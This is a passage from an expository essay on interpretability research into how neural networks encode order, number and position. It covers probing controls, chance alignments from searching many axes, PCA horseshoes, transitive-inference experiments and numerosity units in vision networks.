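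The trained network had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. It split information about a single concept among disconnected parts, and features that should have been independent affected one another. The Picbreeder network came much closer to the opposite, a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each feature and little interference between them. When they varied individual weights, the Picbreeder network produced much more coherent variations on its subject than the trained network did.

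Because the researchers could check every input, the comparison shows unusually clearly that a network's outputs don't determine its internal structure. It gives much less evidence about why the two networks differ. One grew gradually and was shaped by human choices, while the other started with its full architecture and a single picture to copy. Many of the units compute functions such as sines and bell curves, which suit symmetrical images and are rare in large models. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and offer it as an analogy for language models. They don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fracture, and they suspect that the single fixed objective is the cause.

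That suspicion is plausible. A network that only ever draws one skull is no better off for being able to change the jaw without changing the eyes, just as a frog with one task doesn't benefit from tasting differences that matter only for another task. A language model has many more tasks, which might reward shared mechanisms, but we can't tell from the skull network whether they do.

A fractured representation can also be ordered. A network could encode the counts 1 to 9 in order in one group of units and 10 to 19 in order in another, without placing both ranges on a common line. A language model that did arithmetic with many small rules, each covering a limited range of numbers, would be fractured in this way.

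### Values and moves in a maze

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, allows a more controlled comparison because researchers can keep the network and task fixed and change only what the network learns to predict. Suppose four rooms form a square, with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The best move is right from the top-left room and up from the bottom-right room. Reflecting the square across the diagonal from start to goal and swapping "up" with "right" exchanges these two rooms but leaves the task unchanged. Merging the two rooms therefore gives a smaller task with the same solution. The mapping from the full task to the smaller one is a homomorphism, since it preserves moves and rewards but can map several rooms to one state.

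Some agents learn values, meaning how much reward to expect, and for them the two rooms are alike because both are one step from the goal. Others learn a policy directly, meaning which move to make, and have to tell the two rooms apart. They could instead merge the top-left room with the starting room, where moving right is also a best move, even though the starting room is farther from the goal.

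Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested this in a maze with six two-way choices, modelled on an earlier one built for mice. They trained one network with DQN, an algorithm that learns values, and another with PPO, which mainly learns a policy. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both solved the maze. Halvagal and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between activations at every pair of positions. In the DQN network, activations were similar for positions that the maze's symmetries exchange but not for positions that merely shared a best move, and the reverse was true in the PPO network.

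Some symmetric pairs also shared a best move, so one pattern might have been a by-product of the other. Only 2.4 per cent of all pairs were symmetric, whereas 30 per cent shared a best move. Most symmetric pairs (62 per cent) shared a best move, which explains why the DQN network showed a slight similarity between pairs with the same best move. But only 5 per cent of the pairs with the same best move were symmetric, far too few to explain the PPO result. DQN also differs from PPO in learning from stored experience instead of fresh runs. To check whether this mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained a network on a smaller maze with SARSA, which learns values from fresh runs. That network developed the same pattern as the DQN network.

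PPO's objective does include value estimates, which make learning steadier, and in this experiment the same encoder was used to choose moves and estimate values. The encoder's activations still followed the moves, and PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Including a term in the loss that rewards a structure may therefore not be enough if another term has a stronger effect on the shared layers.

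These measurements concern which positions a network represents as similar. Expected reward rises as an agent approaches the goal, so ordering positions by distance would help the value learner, but Halvagal and colleagues did not test whether its activations lie in that order. Their finding supports the claim that networks retain distinctions selectively, but it does not establish ordinal or metric structure.

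What a network merges may affect what it can learn next. On three Atari games, DQN agents generally gained more from earlier training on another game than PPO agents, which mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN's clear failure was in transferring from Space Invaders to Pong, whose mirror symmetries run in different directions. The experiments used three runs per condition, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation.

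They also gave the maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, as a written task with no further training. Positions with the same best move had similar activations however the prompt described the maze. Symmetric positions had more similar activations than other positions at the same depth when the prompt showed the maze as a tree drawn in text characters, but not when it listed the same connections one by one. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its training objective can't by itself explain the difference. For a language model, the structure of the encoding also depends on the context.

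### Several formats in one language model

If a change of prompt can alter the structure, there may be no single answer to how language models encode quantities. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that one model can contain several formats of representation at once. Some representations are nominal, as when a tokeniser assigns arbitrary identifiers to words. Others are analogue, with states whose arrangement mirrors an arrangement in the world. Still others are structural in the sense that Shea reserves for maps, because some operation uses the relations between states.

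Mallory finds such an operation in attention. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token has its own activation at each layer. An attention head multiplies each activation by one learned weight matrix to produce a query and by another to produce a key. It then scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key entry by entry and adding up the products. The higher the score, the more information passes from the second token to the first. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one hidden state has no built-in step that compares two activations in this way.

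The circular code for 1 to 5, in which neighbouring values are 30 degrees apart, illustrates the effect. If a head used the activations unchanged as queries and keys, the token for 1 would score 1.00 with another 1, 0.87 with a 2, 0.50 with a 3 and 0 with a 4. How close two numbers are would directly control how much information passes between their tokens. With a one-hot code, the token for 1 would score 1 with another 1 and 0 with everything else.

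Ordered scores do not prove that the activations are ordered, because the learned matrices can supply the order. Given enough dimensions, a head can also produce the first set of scores from one-hot codes by storing a separate score for every pair of values in its weights. However, this table needs 25 entries for five values and a million for a thousand, and the entries for pairs that never appeared in training are not learned. With an ordered code, the head can apply the same few weights to every pair.

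Mallory has accepted Maley's argument that representation requires only a homomorphism, but rejects Maley's view that a map is just a thermometer with more dimensions. For Mallory, extra dimensions make no difference unless some computation depends on the relations they create. Attention makes such computations possible throughout a language model, but a particular head's weights determine whether it compares two dates by their distance or by a learned table of pairs.

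## How to tell real order from an artefact of the analysis

A linear probe can read the values 1 to 5 perfectly from one-hot codes because the probe's weights supply the order, as an attention head's weights also can. Testing the probe on new inputs with the same five values doesn't reveal this, because the probe has already learned a weight for each value's unit.

It is more revealing to leave one value out of the probe's training altogether. If the probe never sees a 5, nothing sets the weight of the unit for 5. A probe that keeps its weights as small as possible sets it to zero and outputs only its constant, which is the average of the other values, 2.5. Leaving out each value in turn gives estimates of 3.5, 3.25, 3, 2.75 and 2.5 for 1 to 5, so the estimates run backwards. (The 3 is right only because 1, 2, 4 and 5 happen to average 3. A researcher who left out only the middle value would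 be fooled.)

The table compares three codes from the opening section by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The scrambled labels are 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4.

| Code | True labels, all values in training | Scrambled labels, all values in training | True labels, tested value left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
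| Line | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Circle, 30 degrees per step | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

On the circle, the estimates for the left-out values are 1.47, 1.81, 3.00, 4.19 and 4.53. The errors are largest for 1 and 5, where the probe has to extrapolate beyond the values it has seen instead of interpolating between them. Extrapolation fails completely further round the circle, where a probe trained on 1 to 5 outputs 4.12 for 8, exactly what it outputs for 4. Interpolation tests whether a value lies among its neighbours. Extrapolation also tests whether the code continues in a straight line, so an ordered code can still fail at it. With a cyclic variable such as the day of the week, every left-out value has neighbours on both sides. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports accurate readings of left-out weekdays from a probe trained on the other six.

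Negative scores also need careful interpretation. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, held out each of the digits 0 to 9 in turn in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and R² fell below zero in some middle layers. Singh attributes this to the token "0", which lies far from the other digits. But ten one-hot codes, which have no order, would score −0.23 on the same test, so the negative scores could also mean that the digits have no usable order in those layers. Repeating the test without 0 would help distinguish the two explanations.

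A successful readout is easily mistaken for evidence of order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear readouts of ordered labels on models that take both images and text. With suitable prompts, the readouts' rank correlation with the true labels was at least 0.756 for every model and dataset. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists rise together, −1 when one falls as the other rises, and near 0 when they are unrelated.) The activations therefore contain information about the labels, but may not represent them in order. Suppose five equally common grades had one-hot codes, which have no order, plus enough noise to make the readout wrong a fifth of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other grades. The correlation would still be 0.75.

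*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could predict the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 from activations, and also 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. The paper infers that the activations encode order, but a linear method can fit any four labels, including 3, 1, 4, 2, to four points that spread over three dimensions. If the points were evenly spaced on a line, the method could fit only evenly spaced labels, so its success with 1, 3, 9, 27 is evidence against that arrangement.

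### Controls on the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random label everywhere it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

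A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

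*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are unlike real language because they make a word such as "love" always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompts reached 74 per cent on random labels, and questioned the assumption that such success must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. Control tasks have nonetheless remained a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probes.

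For ordered values, the natural control is to shuffle the labels among the values, as in the table's scrambled column. This works if there are many more values than dimensions. With only five values and thousands of units, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even if the activations lie roughly along a line, because it can use small deviations from that line. A better test in that case is to leave some values out when fitting the probe and check whether it predicts them correctly.

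A good control also has to rule out the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. Probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position can still use this shortcut, but all 50 of the main probes beat them, so position alone doesn't explain the result. Counts raise the same problem, since the third item in a list usually comes later in the text than the second.

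Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training produced the order. A wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the relative distances between its inputs, so a network that receives a lamp's brightness has ordered activations before it learns anything. Some untrained networks also contain units tuned to particular numbers. Such order is real, but it comes from the inputs or the architecture. Training did produce the order in Singh's small transformers, which learned to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order. The items' positions along the main axis of the embeddings were essentially random before training and followed the hidden order afterwards.

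### Searching many directions

Suppose five activations, one for each value from 1 to 5, are all equally far from one another, as in a one-hot code, and a researcher orders them along a random axis. All 120 orders are equally likely. Two of them, 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, match the number line, so the chance of a false hit is 2/120, or 1 in 60. For n values, the chance is 2/n!.

If a variable has five values, a researcher who inspects ten axes in each of 32 layers should expect about five of the 320 axes to put the values in perfect ascending or descending order by chance. If the axes are independent, the chance of at least one such axis is 99.5 per cent. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so false hits tend to occur in runs, although their expected number stays the same. An ordering that persists over several layers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A rank correlation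 of at least 0.9 in either direction is even more common, occurring by chance on 1 axis in 12, or about 27 of the 320.

Using more values reduces the chance of a perfect order by luck, to 1 in 2,520 for seven values and about 1 in 1.8 million for ten. Testing an axis on new inputs with the same five values adds little evidence, because the five groups of activations stay in the same positions. For stronger evidence, the axis has to place new values correctly or order the same values in a separately trained network.

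Singh's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show why the number of axes matters. At each layer, Singh took whichever of the top three axes best matched the items' order, and reports correlations of about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. If the items were in random positions, the best of three axes would reach 0.81 for ten digits only about 1 time in 75, but 0.41 for twelve months about half the time. The weak correlation for months is therefore hardly evidence of a cycle, as Singh takes it to be, though the months may still form one. On a perfect circle, the correlation with a single axis could be anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on how the circle is turned.

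### Arches and waves

The axes in such searches usually come from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These axes are not random and have regular shapes of their own.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance d between two members as the share of votes on which they disagreed, and converted it to 1 − e^(−d), which gives less weight to differences between large distances. When they applied multidimensional scaling to the converted distances, the members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

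Their explanation assumes that members lie at equal intervals along a straight line from left to right. Given the exact distances, the method would return that line. With the converted distances, a member at position x, from −1/2 to 1/2, gets roughly the coordinates sin(3.67x) and cos(6.39x), each multiplied by a constant, and these trace a horseshoe. The curve shows the members' order, but not which end is left. The sine peaks at x = 0.43, shortly before the end, so the tips turn inward, and sorting members by the first coordinate alone would misplace some of those near the extremes.

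Five values are enough to produce the effect. Suppose that the similarity between two activations is 1 for the same value and halves with each step between values. PCA then puts 1 to 5 at these positions:

| Value | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The plotted points form a U, in which 5 is slightly closer to 1 than 4 is (distances of 1.236 and 1.245). In the full space, 5 is further from 1 than 4 is (1.369 and 1.323). The U-shaped number codes that Shangguan and colleagues saw in a robot's visual network may partly reflect the same distortion, in which case 1 and 10 would be further apart than they appear in the plot.

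An arch with the values in sequence is evidence of order, because it appears only if nearby values are more similar than distant ones. One-hot codes spread equally in all directions and give no arch. The fall in similarity with distance is enough to explain the bend, but we can't tell from the arch what causes that fall. Suppose an experimenter always presents the counts in order from 1 to 5 while a brain's activity drifts, taking a random step of equal size between recordings. In many dimensions, such steps are nearly at right angles, so squared distances grow in proportion to the number of steps. The first axis then contains about 65 per cent of the variance, and the counts lie along it in perfect order, even if nothing in the brain represents number. Presenting the counts in random order rules out this explanation.

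*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces waves from signals that merely vary smoothly, or from brief signals that are shifted in time. The same mathematics applies to the weekdays in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, where any table whose entries depend only on separation round a cycle has waves as its modes. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects principal components with waves in physical systems that have the same kind of symmetry. Waves across a range of numbers therefore suggest that how similar two numbers are depends on the gap between them, but they don't show that a network calculates with waves.

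PCA can also miss structure. Dyer and Kording show that points tracing the outline of a dinosaur, which is a single curve, can have the same principal components as a shapeless cloud. Averaging also hides structure. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average activations for each value can lie along a line when the individual activations don't. For example, half the activations for the value 3 might be far to one side of the line and half far to the other.

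### Newman's problem

Searching for an axis that happens to work is a mild case of a problem that philosophers have discussed for a century. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that one can impose any structure on a set with the right number of members (recounted in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac, 2019). If any relation will do, then knowing the world's structure amounts to knowing only how many things it contains.

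Maley's scrambled thermometer is one example. Likewise, there are 120 ways to pair five counts with five distinct activations, and each pairing is an isomorphism if the activations are ordered to match.

Isaac replies that a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until someone specifies the relations it preserves. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one-to-one, but no such pairing preserves their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two. One could invent an order for the fractions that matched, but that would change the question. Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. David Lewis had argued that some relations are privileged because they are natural, but Isaac thinks it is enough for investigators to accept certain relations as candidates beforehand.

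*Neural Representations Unobserved* adds that the relation must stay the same throughout. A map that showed some distances between cities by spacing and others by colour would not qualify, even if every entry were correct. Similarly, finding 1 to 5 in order on one axis of a network's representation and 6 to 10 in order on another does not establish a single number line. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the layer, the measure of distance and the rule for picking an axis before looking at the labels.

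### A test for each claim

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The values are distinct | A probe's accuracy on new inputs | The same probe with labels shuffled among individual inputs |
| The values are in order | Rank correlation between value and position on an axis, or between gaps and distances | Labels shuffled among the values, with the whole search repeated each time |
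| Straight-line distances match | The full table of distances between activations | Shuffled labels, and codes that keep only order |
| Distances along a curve match | Shortest paths through neighbouring activations | The same, with neighbours chosen without using the labels |
| The values form a cycle | A loop that survives over a wide range of scales | Random points with the same overall spread |
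| Training produced the structure | Any of the above | The same network before training |

Shuffling the labels tests whether the structure could be due to chance, but it doesn't distinguish a metric code from one that only preserves order. If a network represents the numbers 1 to 5 at positions proportional to their logarithms, the ten pairwise distances have a correlation of 0.88 with the true numerical differences, even though the step from 1 to 2 is three times as long as the step from 4 to 5. A study that claims metric structure therefore needs to show that the true differences fit the measured distances better than this kind of uneven spacing does, and it should also compare the individual steps.

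The baseline for comparison may also be well above zero, because in high dimensions even unrelated sets of activations get substantial scores on some measures of similarity. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes how Gröger and colleagues (2026) estimated this baseline when studying whether different networks represent the same items similarly. They repeatedly shuffled which item in one network was paired with which in the other. After they corrected for the baseline, the reported trend towards a shared global geometry largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

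Measuring distance along a curve can make a code look metric just because the researcher used the labels to draw the curve. One-hot codes, for example, are all equally far apart. But if a researcher joins them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and adds up the steps, the path from 1 to 5 is exactly four times as long as the path from 1 to 2. If the activations alone determine which points are neighbours, the two distances are equal.

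For cycles, topology provides a test that doesn't depend on exact distances. The test joins all pairs of points closer than some threshold, fills in every triangle whose three sides are joined, and gradually raises the threshold. Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 form a loop at a threshold of 0.87, and the loop fills in at 1.95. Seven one-hot codes all join at 1.41 and never form a loop. The test doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them can't serve as the comparison, and checking whether the days are in calendar order requires a separate test. Seven days can be arranged round a loop in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of these is calendar order.

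## Small networks trained on tasks with a known structure

When researchers invent a task, they can make the inputs arbitrary and hide a known structure in the answers. If the trained network's activations then match that structure, it can't have come from the inputs. Transitive inference, a task from psychology, does this for order. The learner sees only comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ranking, such as A over B and B over C, and later must compare items it has never seen together, such as B and D. A learner that stored each comparison as a separate fact would have to guess the answers for these new pairs.

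### A line built from neighbouring pairs

Singh trained one-layer transformers on this task with 10, 15 or 20 items, each a separate token. With 15 items, the training data contained 28 comparisons (14 neighbouring pairs in both orders), which left 182 for the test. The network soon learned the training comparisons. It began to get comparisons between distant items right only later, as the items' embeddings moved towards a line. When the network performed best, an item's position on the main axis correlated at 0.96 with its rank.

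The network's confidence, meaning the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, grew with the difference in rank. Similarly, people and animals are usually faster and more accurate when two items are further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. One would expect the opposite from a learner that worked from B to F through all the pairs in between.

Singh attributes the line to weight decay, which favours small embeddings. Suppose the network compares two items by their positions along one direction, and neighbours must be at least 1 apart. With five items, the smallest embeddings that meet this condition lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Wider gaps or components at right angles to the line would make the embeddings larger without helping to meet the condition. Weight decay therefore favours an evenly spaced line, which is metric as well as ordinal. In Singh's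 experiments, runs without weight decay never formed a line.

In the trained networks, however, the end items lie further out than they would with even spacing. Singh attributes this to their having only one neighbour each, but the same is true in the calculation above, where the steps are equal. A softer version of the problem does give the observed shape. Suppose that the network minimises the sum of the squared shortfall of each gap between neighbours from 1 and the squared position of each item. The best positions are then −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The items are in perfect order, but the step from the first to the second is as long as the two steps from the second to the fourth combined.

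Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs degraded as training continued, and Singh reports all results from when that accuracy peaked.

Singh looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B for digits, months and adjectives of size. The adjectives fell roughly in order, with the words for small things at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. The digits were ordered along the second axis, because the first mainly separated zero from the rest. Singh calls the digits the clearest case in one passage and the adjectives the clearest in another. The directions that best predicted rank in the three domains were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.2, and Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order.

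The evidence for separate axes is weak. Each domain has only about ten words, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so a fitted direction depends heavily on the particular words chosen, and this could hide a component that the domains share. Fitting a direction to the digits and testing it on the adjectives would be more informative. Singh also didn't intervene on the model's activations, so the language-model results are correlational.

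### Rankings with an exception

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed a simpler learner with a wide layer of random features and a trained readout that is penalised for large weights. They prove that it answers every untrained pair by subtracting one learned rank from another. For trained pairs, it can add a memorised correction.

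How much a learner relies on ranks rather than memory depends on how its features combine the two items. If each item contributes separately, the learner uses only ranks. If every pair has its own feature, the learner is a lookup table and can't answer new pairs. Cheng and Lippl measure where a network falls between these extremes on a scale from 0 (separate contributions) to 1 (a feature for every pair). A typical network with one hidden layer scores below 0.3, so ordinary networks are much closer to ranks than to a lookup table even before training.

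A learner can still acquire a ranking when some of the training data contradict it. Suppose it is trained on neighbouring pairs from the chain A, B, C, D, E, F, G, where each item beats the next, plus one exception in which E beats C. If the weight penalty is strong, each item's rank is proportional to its wins minus its losses in training. C has one win and two losses, while E has two wins and one loss, so E ranks above C. Cheng and Lippl find that the ranks typically run backwards across such a loop but keep the right order on either side of it. If the ranks rise too far within the loop, the learner wrongly places F above B, although the exception involved neither. Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned language models on similar rankings, and these mostly followed the order but made systematic mistakes of the predicted kind.

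### When copying is enough

Training a network on neighbouring pairs doesn't always lead it to arrange the items along a line. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers on rankings of seven hand-drawn characters. In one version, the ranking never changed, so the network could store it in its weights. After training on neighbouring pairs, it scored above chance on pairs at every distance in the ranking, and did better on more distant pairs. Along the main axis of its last hidden layer, the pairs lay in order of their signed difference in rank, from A against G to G against A, where A and G are the characters at the two ends of the ranking.

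In the other version, the characters and their ranking changed with every example, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers. The training question was always one of the listed pairs, so the network only had to find it in the prompt and copy the answer. It learned to do this, but it could not answer unlisted pairs unless one of the items came at the end of the ranking. The two main axes of its activations also didn't separate D against F from F against D.

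When the training questions included distant pairs, the network learned to answer them but showed no distance effect. The effect appeared when Geerts and colleagues first trained the network on linear regression, which requires inferring numerical weights from examples in the prompt. The main axis of the network's activations then also separated pairs by their difference in rank.

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied when a network relies on stored ranks. They pretrained transformers on 100 rankings of the same items, gave each ranking its own cue, and varied how unequal the rankings' frequencies were. The networks got better at recalling familiar orders and worse at working out new ones from the prompt when a few rankings dominated, and the reverse happened when all the rankings were equally common. Over a broad range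 of frequency distributions between these extremes, the same networks did both well.

On new rankings, these networks worked through the listed pairs step by step. They needed more steps for distant items and made more mistakes on them, so the distance effect was reversed. Forty people who took the same two tests were also more accurate with distant items on a ranking they had learned, but less accurate and slower with them on a new one.

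Russin and colleagues also erased the direction that encoded rank at every layer of the small networks. Accuracy fell substantially on the familiar ranking but stayed largely intact when the networks reasoned from the prompt. Erasing the corresponding direction for the populations of US states in the language model Qwen3-32B had the same effect. The two methods also seem to compete during learning. When a small network learned a fixed ranking with its prompt-reading attention heads disabled, it later did better on pairs far apart in that ranking.

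### Order that appears after a delay

Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on pairs of items in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*. There were seven items, each a random list of 100 numbers, and a delay between the two items in a pair meant that the network had to hold the first in memory until the second arrived. They trained 200 networks in each of ten set-ups. Half of the set-ups allowed training to change all the weights, while the other half kept the input weights random and changed only the connections within the network. The set-ups also differed in how tightly they constrained the network, from small starting weights with strong penalties on weights and activity to large starting weights with no penalties.

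All 2,000 networks learned every training pair. The table shows how many also got every untrained pair right.

| Constraint | Input weights also trained | Input weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| High | 200 | 181 |
| Intermediate | 198 | 165 |
| Low | 192 | 110 |
| Lowest | 162 | 65 |

This fits the theories in which small starting weights and weight penalties produce order. In the least constrained set-up with fixed inputs, two thirds of the networks got all the neighbouring pairs right but some distant pairs wrong.

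The most constrained networks with trainable inputs compared items by subtraction, using an ordered code. Each item moved the network's activity along a line by an amount that depended on its rank, and during the delay the activity rotated by about half a circle. Suppose A moves it by 3, B by 2, C by 1 and D by 0. If B comes first, the rotation changes 2 into −2. If D comes next, the total is −2, and if A comes next, it is +1, so the sign of the total indicates which item ranks higher.

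Other networks reached perfect task scores without starting from a line. Kay and colleagues measured how close the seven items' states were to a straight line, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which random points averaged 0.28. The constrained networks with trainable inputs scored 0.65 early in the delay and 0.91 at its end. Those with fixed inputs started near chance, at about 0.29, and the most constrained of them reached 0.73 by the end. In the least constrained networks with trainable inputs, the score fell from 0.49 to 0.39. In some networks, the items' states formed a V. Measuring the geometry only when an item first appeared would have missed the order in half of the set-ups.

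People don't seem to use the simple method. The constrained networks with trainable inputs responded faster when the top or bottom item of the ranking came second, but 65 per cent of 292 people who did the task with a one-second delay were faster when that item came first. Most of the other networks were also faster when it came first.

### Joining two lists

A network can learn two rankings correctly without combining them. In one brain-imaging experiment, 34 people learned two separate rankings of six unfamiliar objects from pairs of objects adjacent in rank. Both they and a small network trained on the same pairs then matched the rankings by position, treating the second object in one as roughly equal to the second in the other. In the network's hidden layer, the two rankings formed overlapping lines. Activity in the people's parietal and frontal cortex had a similar arrangement, but the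 lines were curved.

The people then saw 20 trials on one new pair, which showed that the lowest object in the first list ranked above the highest in the second. Many of them inferred that every object in the first list ranked above every object in the second, and on average the two lines in their brain activity became one long line. The network learned the new pair as an exception and left the lists overlapping, even after much longer training. The network joined the lists only when the researchers added a record of how certain each learned relation was, so that moving one object also moved the rest of its list.

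Gradient descent had arranged each list along a line, but training on the new pair didn't require it to move the other ten objects. If the network had been trained on all the pairs together from the start, they would have formed a single chain of twelve. Networks whose connections keep changing while they do the task can join lists. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, such networks learned the lists ABCD and EFGH, then linked them after learning the pair DE.

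### Numbers of dots

Research on number in vision networks began with a network trained to recognise objects. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that it contained units tuned to particular numbers of dots, much like the number neurons of monkeys and crows. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, then found similar tuning without any useful training. They randomly shuffled the weights in each convolutional layer of the vision network AlexNet and showed it between 1 and 30 dots. The team published the full study in 2021.

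Both groups traced the tuning to units whose activity steadily rises or falls with number, according to the summary in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that for one to five dots a rising unit responds with 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7, and a falling unit with 7, 7, 6, 4 and 0. A unit that adds the two responds with 7, 11, 12, 11 and 7, so it is tuned to three. Even random filters can produce the rising and falling units, because the image changes gradually as dots are added.

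*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) disputes that the object-recognition network had a number sense, and attributes the original finding to a small sample of test images. The original study classified 9.6 per cent of units as number-selective, using seven images for each combination of number and image type. The share fell to about 2 per cent with 20 images per combination, and to zero with 80.

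False positives alone can't explain a fall to zero, because a significance test produces about the same share of them at any sample size. The criterion for number-selective units also required that image type have no significant effect, and with more images even slight effects become detectable. The result therefore shows that no unit responded purely to number. A group of units that respond to both number and image type could still encode the order of the numbers.

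Training on objects does seem to contribute to number coding for realistic pictures. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compares AlexNet before and after training and attributes the network's population code for the number of objects in a scene to experience with structured images, possibly because the network has to separate objects from their background. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units in a trained network that responded most to an empty display and less as the number of items rose, which puts zero at the bottom of the scale. Removing those units specifically impaired the network's judgements of zero.

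Written numerals are a harder test, because a digit's shape is unrelated to the number it represents. Strock, Liu and colleagues, in *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, trained vision networks to tell which of two dot arrays had more dots, then connected the dots to handwritten digits in one of two ways. Some networks learned to judge whether a dot array or a digit represented the larger number. Others learned to give dot arrays and digits the same nine labels, while continuing to practise comparing dots.

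The researchers then tested both groups on pairs of digits, which neither had practised. The networks that had compared across formats got 82 per cent right, and those that had learned shared labels got 59 per cent, where guessing would give 50. To measure the geometry, Strock and colleagues found the direction along which the average activations best followed number, then correlated the digits' positions along it with those of the dots. The correlation was 0.94 after comparison and 0.47 after labelling. Fitting the direction to the numbers inflates the correlation, but the same method gave only 0.25 before the networks had learned to connect digits with dots.

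In both groups, the dots already had an order that the digits could have taken on. The comparison task required them to do so, since the network can't determine whether 6 is more than four dots without placing 6 relative to them. The labels were one-hot, like the targets that lead to neural collapse, and required only that the network give the same answer for six dots and the digit 6. When the networks trained with labels were later trained to compare digits, their correlation rose to 0.92.

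### Grids for position

Some networks trained to track their location from their own movements develop units that resemble the grid cells of rats, which fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points across a floor. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks can track position well without forming grids, and that grids depend on researchers' design choices, especially the target outputs. They disputed the view of many researchers, who took the grid-like units as a sign that tracking position naturally leads to a grid.

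A simplified calculation in one dimension shows how much the targets matter. Suppose that the network has to reproduce the activity of many simulated place cells spread evenly over the space. How similar the targets are at two positions then depends only on the distance between them, so, as with the weekdays in text, the strongest patterns are waves. If each place cell's response is a simple bump of width σ, the longest wave is the strongest, and no grid appears. If each response is a bump of width σ minus a wider one of width 2σ with the same area, the strength of a wave with frequency k depends on

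e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²),

which is zero for very long waves and highest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ. With σ at 10 centimetres, the strongest pattern repeats every 65 centimetres. With σ at 20, it repeats every 131. The network learns the repetition, but the experimenter's choice of bump determines whether there is any and how far apart the peaks are.

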